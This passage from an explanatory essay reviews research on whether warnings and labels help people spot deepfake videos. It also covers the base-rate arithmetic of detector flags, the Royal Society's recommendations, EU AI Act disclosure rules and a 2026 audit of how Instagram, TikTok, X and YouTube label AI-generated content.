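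It is less clear that video is the cause, because neither team compared the deepfake with a written confession or accusation carrying the same label, and people often keep relying on written claims after a correction. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 earlier studies in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* and found the evidence that deepfakes are more persuasive than other misinformation inconclusive, partly because many of the studies lacked such a comparison.

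These experiments used video, like the Cruise study, but their labels identified the fakes, which was the task Lewis and colleagues gave participants. They therefore do not change the detection result, but they do qualify the case for labelling that might be drawn from it. Labelling fakes for people who cannot spot them reduces the harm but does not undo it. The labels in these experiments were also hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and a small tag in a feed would probably have less effect.

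Labels may also change beliefs without changing behaviour. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made people more likely to believe that a post was AI-generated but did not significantly change whether they would like, share or comment on it. The paper also cites the doubling of detection reported in the 2022 working paper by Lewis and colleagues, although their published article, which had by then been out for more than a year, does not include that result.

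### Trust in unlabelled and genuine content

Lewis and colleagues suspected that their warning had made people doubt the genuine clips, but they had no unwarned group for comparison. The bribery experiment compared a general warning with no warning. Some participants read only a reminder that deepfake videos exist before they watched the genuine recording. Their average guilt rating was 1.49, compared with 2.18 without the reminder. They were not significantly more likely to call the recording a deepfake, so the reminder seems to have weakened the video as evidence without persuading them that it was fake. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 39 people, but the result agrees with what Ternovski and colleagues had found and makes Lewis and colleagues' suspicion more plausible.

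Labels on individual posts could have the opposite effect, because when some posts are labeled, people may assume that someone has checked the rest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this for *Implied Authenticity Effect?* in a preregistered experiment with 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve posts with still images, mostly about politics. Six were genuine and six were AI-generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the six fakes carried a label. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

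The labels lowered belief in the fakes that carried them by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and raised belief in unlabelled images by about 2 points. The rise was statistically significant for genuine images, where more belief is an improvement. For unlabelled fakes it was about 1 point and could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the rise really differed between genuine images and unlabelled fakes. It therefore remains possible, but unproven, that labelling some fakes makes people believe the unlabelled ones more. Even a 1-point rise could matter on a platform that labels few of its fakes.

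This result is consistent with the suspicion that Lewis and colleagues reported. When individual items are labelled, people can relax about the unlabelled ones, but a warning about a whole set gives them a reason to doubt every clip. To find out whether that doubt lasts beyond the task, researchers would have to show people more genuine videos afterwards and compare their trust with that of an unwarned group.

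The wording of a label also matters, since "AI-generated" describes an image's origin but not whether it misleads. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels disclosing the use of AI with labels warning about misleading content, in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that said the image was AI-generated and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

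Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels, but the text under the "Misleading" label also disclosed that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups received that information. The American experiments cannot establish whether a plain "AI-generated" label damages trust in truthful content, because all their images were misleading and each participant saw only one post.

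## What the findings mean for platforms and lawmakers

Lewis and colleagues found that most viewers cannot pick out a good deepfake, even when they know that one is coming. A warning therefore can't work just by making people look harder, and viewers will hold accurate beliefs about a video only if they trust whoever issues the warning. The researchers conclude that content moderation may depend on building trust in outside authentication, "particularly automated systems for deepfake detection".

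### From the experiment to the policy

The claim that viewers cannot find the fake is reasonably well supported for the Cruise clip, but it is too strong for deepfakes in general. In a later experiment, viewers recognised 72% of ordinary political deepfakes. Platforms still have to plan for the best fakes as well as the average ones, because some generators now produce clips that most viewers miss.

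This experiment gives less support to the claim that warnings depend on trust. Lewis and colleagues tested a warning about a set of videos, whereas platforms mostly label individual items. Someone who believes an "AI-generated" label doesn't need to find the flaws in the video, so the 21.6% result is not evidence about whether such labels work. It does weaken the case for platforms issuing vague notices and leaving users to check the videos themselves.

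Participants in the experiment never saw a label on a particular clip or learned who had checked it, so the idea that people need to trust such labels is an inference. It is sensible, but it leaves out other evidence people can use, such as a second recording of the same event or a denial from the person shown. Trust may also not be enough, since about half of the people in Clark and Lewandowsky's label experiments who accepted that a video was fake still relied on it.

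The weakest step in the argument is the one from trust to automated detection. Trusting a detector is useful only if it is accurate, and Lewis and colleagues give leading programs an accuracy of 65%, no better than their figure for people. If people shouldn't rely on their own eyes at that accuracy, they have no more reason to rely on a program. The recommendation makes sense only for detectors much more accurate than the ones the article describes.

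### How often a flag would be right

The Bayesian model from the first section shows what a 65% detector would do on a real platform. The model starts from a viewer's expectation that a video is fake. For a program that scans every upload, the starting point is instead the base rate, the share of all videos that are fake.

A program that correctly classifies 65% of fakes and 65% of genuine videos has the same accuracy as the viewers in the first section's example. If one video in five is fake, about 32% of the videos it flags are fake. If only one in a hundred is fake, then out of 10,000 videos the program flags 65 of the 100 fakes and 3,465 genuine videos, so fewer than 2% of the flagged videos are fake.

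The next table keeps the hit rate at 65% and varies the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Flags that are right, one video in five fake | Flags that are right, one in a hundred fake |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 5% | 76% | 12% |
| 1% | 94% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 87% |

Where fakes are rare, a platform that wants people to believe its flags gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching more fakes. If one video in a hundred is fake, and a program flags every fake but also 35% of real videos, only about 3% of the videos it flags will be fake.

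The same arithmetic explains why imperfect flags can help or harm. They may lead viewers to reject more genuine videos as well as more fakes, either because the platform has flagged a genuine video by mistake or because flags on other videos have made viewers suspicious of everything. In terms of odds, the model becomes

odds that a rejected video is fake = (*h* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the prior or base rate. A warning therefore makes rejections more reliable only if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than the false alarm rate. Take viewers who start at 65% and 35%, with one video in five fake. If flags raise their hit rate to 80% and their false alarm rate to 40%, the chance that a rejected video is fake rises from 32% to 33%. If the false alarm rate goes up to 50% instead, the chance falls to 29%.

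The formula counts errors but does not include their consequences. Wrongly flagging genuine footage of a war crime could do more damage than missing a joke deepfake of a film star. Lewis and colleagues mention the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Someone doing this could cite a mistaken flag as support.

It is hard to say how well detectors work on real deepfakes in late 2026. The 65% figure comes from a 2020 paper on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, so it predates today's generators and detectors. The University of Florida's more recent 97% figure is for still pictures of faces, so it is a poor guide to how a program would handle compressed clips in a feed. Neither figure includes the false alarm rate that the table depends on.

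Platforms reveal little about their own detection systems. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, report that YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 without publishing details, and that X names no detection method. YouTube lets creators remove a label the system applied, but not one based on more reliable signals, evidently because it expects the system to make mistakes.

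### What the Royal Society recommended

In its 2022 report, the Royal Society saw a role for automated detection but was more hopeful about provenance, a verifiable record of a media file's origin and edits. Software can attach this record when someone creates a file and add to it with each edit, so that viewers and platforms can check who made the file, when and how. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members included Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Twitter, was already writing a shared technical standard. The Society described the role of technology in general as "important though limited".

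People can read a provenance record without judging the picture, so a fake that has one is no harder to identify when it looks more convincing. But people can also remove the record, and a missing record doesn't prove that a video is fake, because most genuine videos don't have one either.

The Society also advised governments and platforms not to rely on removing scientific misinformation. It found little evidence that removal works and feared that removal would deepen distrust and drive people to harder-to-reach parts of the internet. It preferred to leave the material up while limiting its spread, cutting off its advertising income and attaching fact-check labels.

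That advice does not apply to every deepfake. The Society accepted that removal may be essential for illegal content, and most deepfakes at the time were pornographic. A label does little to help the victim of a fake sexual video, who suffers whether or not viewers believe it is real.

The Royal Society also wanted the UK government to pay for lifelong education in judging information. When it launched the report, the Society argued that older adults are more likely to be targeted with online misinformation and more susceptible to it (Royal Society, 2022). Older participants in the Cruise experiment scored somewhat better than younger ones, though perhaps only because they selected fewer clips. The later experiment with illustrated tips gives some support to teaching, if it is repeated.

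### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has made disclosure a legal duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who must do what.

Companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a way that software can read. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period had ended, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

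Article 50 requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to tell viewers that a deepfake is a deepfake no later than when they first see it. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. For obvious satire, fiction or art, they can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

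The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than the Cruise experiment did. Realistic AI footage of a place or an event, such as a flood that never happened, counts if it would falsely appear authentic, even if it shows no real person.

The Act has a large exception for personal use. According to the European Commission, it does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media, unless the activity regularly earns money or is otherwise professional. Content generated before 2 August 2026 also needs no label, so the Cruise clip is exempt. If a visual effects artist made a similar clip for work today, the artist or the employer would probably have to disclose it.

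Platforms come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections and public security. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the law lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require it. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels on when users reshare the content.

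National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, and the Commission's AI Office covers some systems, including those built into very large platforms. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them an accepted way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission says that enforcement will depend on whether member states give their authorities enough resources.

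The EU has gone beyond requiring disclosure for sexual deepfakes. Jarovsky reports that since 2 December it has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

In the UK, where the Cruise experiment took place, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without the consent of the person shown, but the Act contains no general duty to label deepfakes. British viewers may still benefit from the European rules, which bind providers anywhere in the world if people use their output in the EU. A company that marks its videos for European users may well mark them for everyone.

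### What platforms label in practice

At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They used new accounts to search for five words about AI and 15 words linked to risks such as conflict and elections, including "war", "flood" and "trump". Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 500 posts by hand against the EU's broad definition of a deepfake.

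The 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches included 43 identified deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, so the unlabelled ones were not obscure.

The researchers counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or free of such signs carried an AI label. Either the platforms had caught fakes that experienced researchers couldn't confirm after long inspection, or they had labelled genuine posts by mistake. It is difficult to tell which without the original files.

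Viewers also can't infer much from a missing label. In the risk-related searches, about 11% of the sampled posts were deepfakes, and on average about 9% of all posts from those searches carried an AI label. Roughly 8% of the unlabelled posts were deepfakes.

In September, the team tested the platforms more directly. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them wherever the platform's format allowed. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had an automatic label. The table adds the share of AI labels in the larger collection that users could see without opening the post's description:

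| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible directly |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |

These results are better than those of a test earlier in 2026, in which Instagram labelled 14% of uploads and TikTok about a third, though that test used fewer AI tools. The newer test was also easy, because the researchers did nothing to hide the files' origin and 15 of the 17 carried provenance signals that free tools could read. TikTok still missed both files from OpenAI, and YouTube missed videos made with OpenAI's and Grok's tools. X, which belonged to the provenance coalition when it was Twitter, labelled the smallest share.

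When the researchers downloaded their posts, they found that the platforms had also removed most of the original provenance signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added a new signal to record its label. If someone saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore be unable to recognise it as AI-generated.

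Platforms also remove such content or make it less visible. Instagram's reports to the EU's public database show that it removed or demoted 99.97% of the content in its moderation decisions on synthetic media. The database does not identify labelling decisions, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how often Instagram labels content instead. Still, the figure suggests that removal and demotion remain a large part of moderation, despite the Royal Society's doubts about removal.

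### Whether viewers have an authority they can trust

Lewis and colleagues wanted viewers to have a reliable outside source to consult about a particular video. The 2026 arrangements provide one when an AI tool marks its output and the platform reads the mark. The label is then based on a record rather than on anyone's opinion of the video. The researchers' main worry about warnings was that viewers would dismiss them as politically motivated. That should be harder to do with this kind of label, although the audit did not test whether users trust it more.

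Most of the deepfakes in the risk-related searches had no label from the platform. Creators also supplied about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. People who admit that their own video is fake are usually believable, but those who want to deceive have no reason to admit it, and they can use a tool that leaves no mark or remove the mark. It is also unknown how often the platforms wrongly label genuine videos as AI-generated, because the researchers uploaded only AI-generated files.

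Even if all AI output were marked, the marks could not authenticate a genuine recording. If a politician dismisses real footage as a deepfake, the absence of an AI mark does not prove the footage is real, because a forger could have removed one. To prove it, the person who filmed it would need a provenance record that begins in the camera and survives each upload, but the platforms in the audit stripped most such signals from the files they received.
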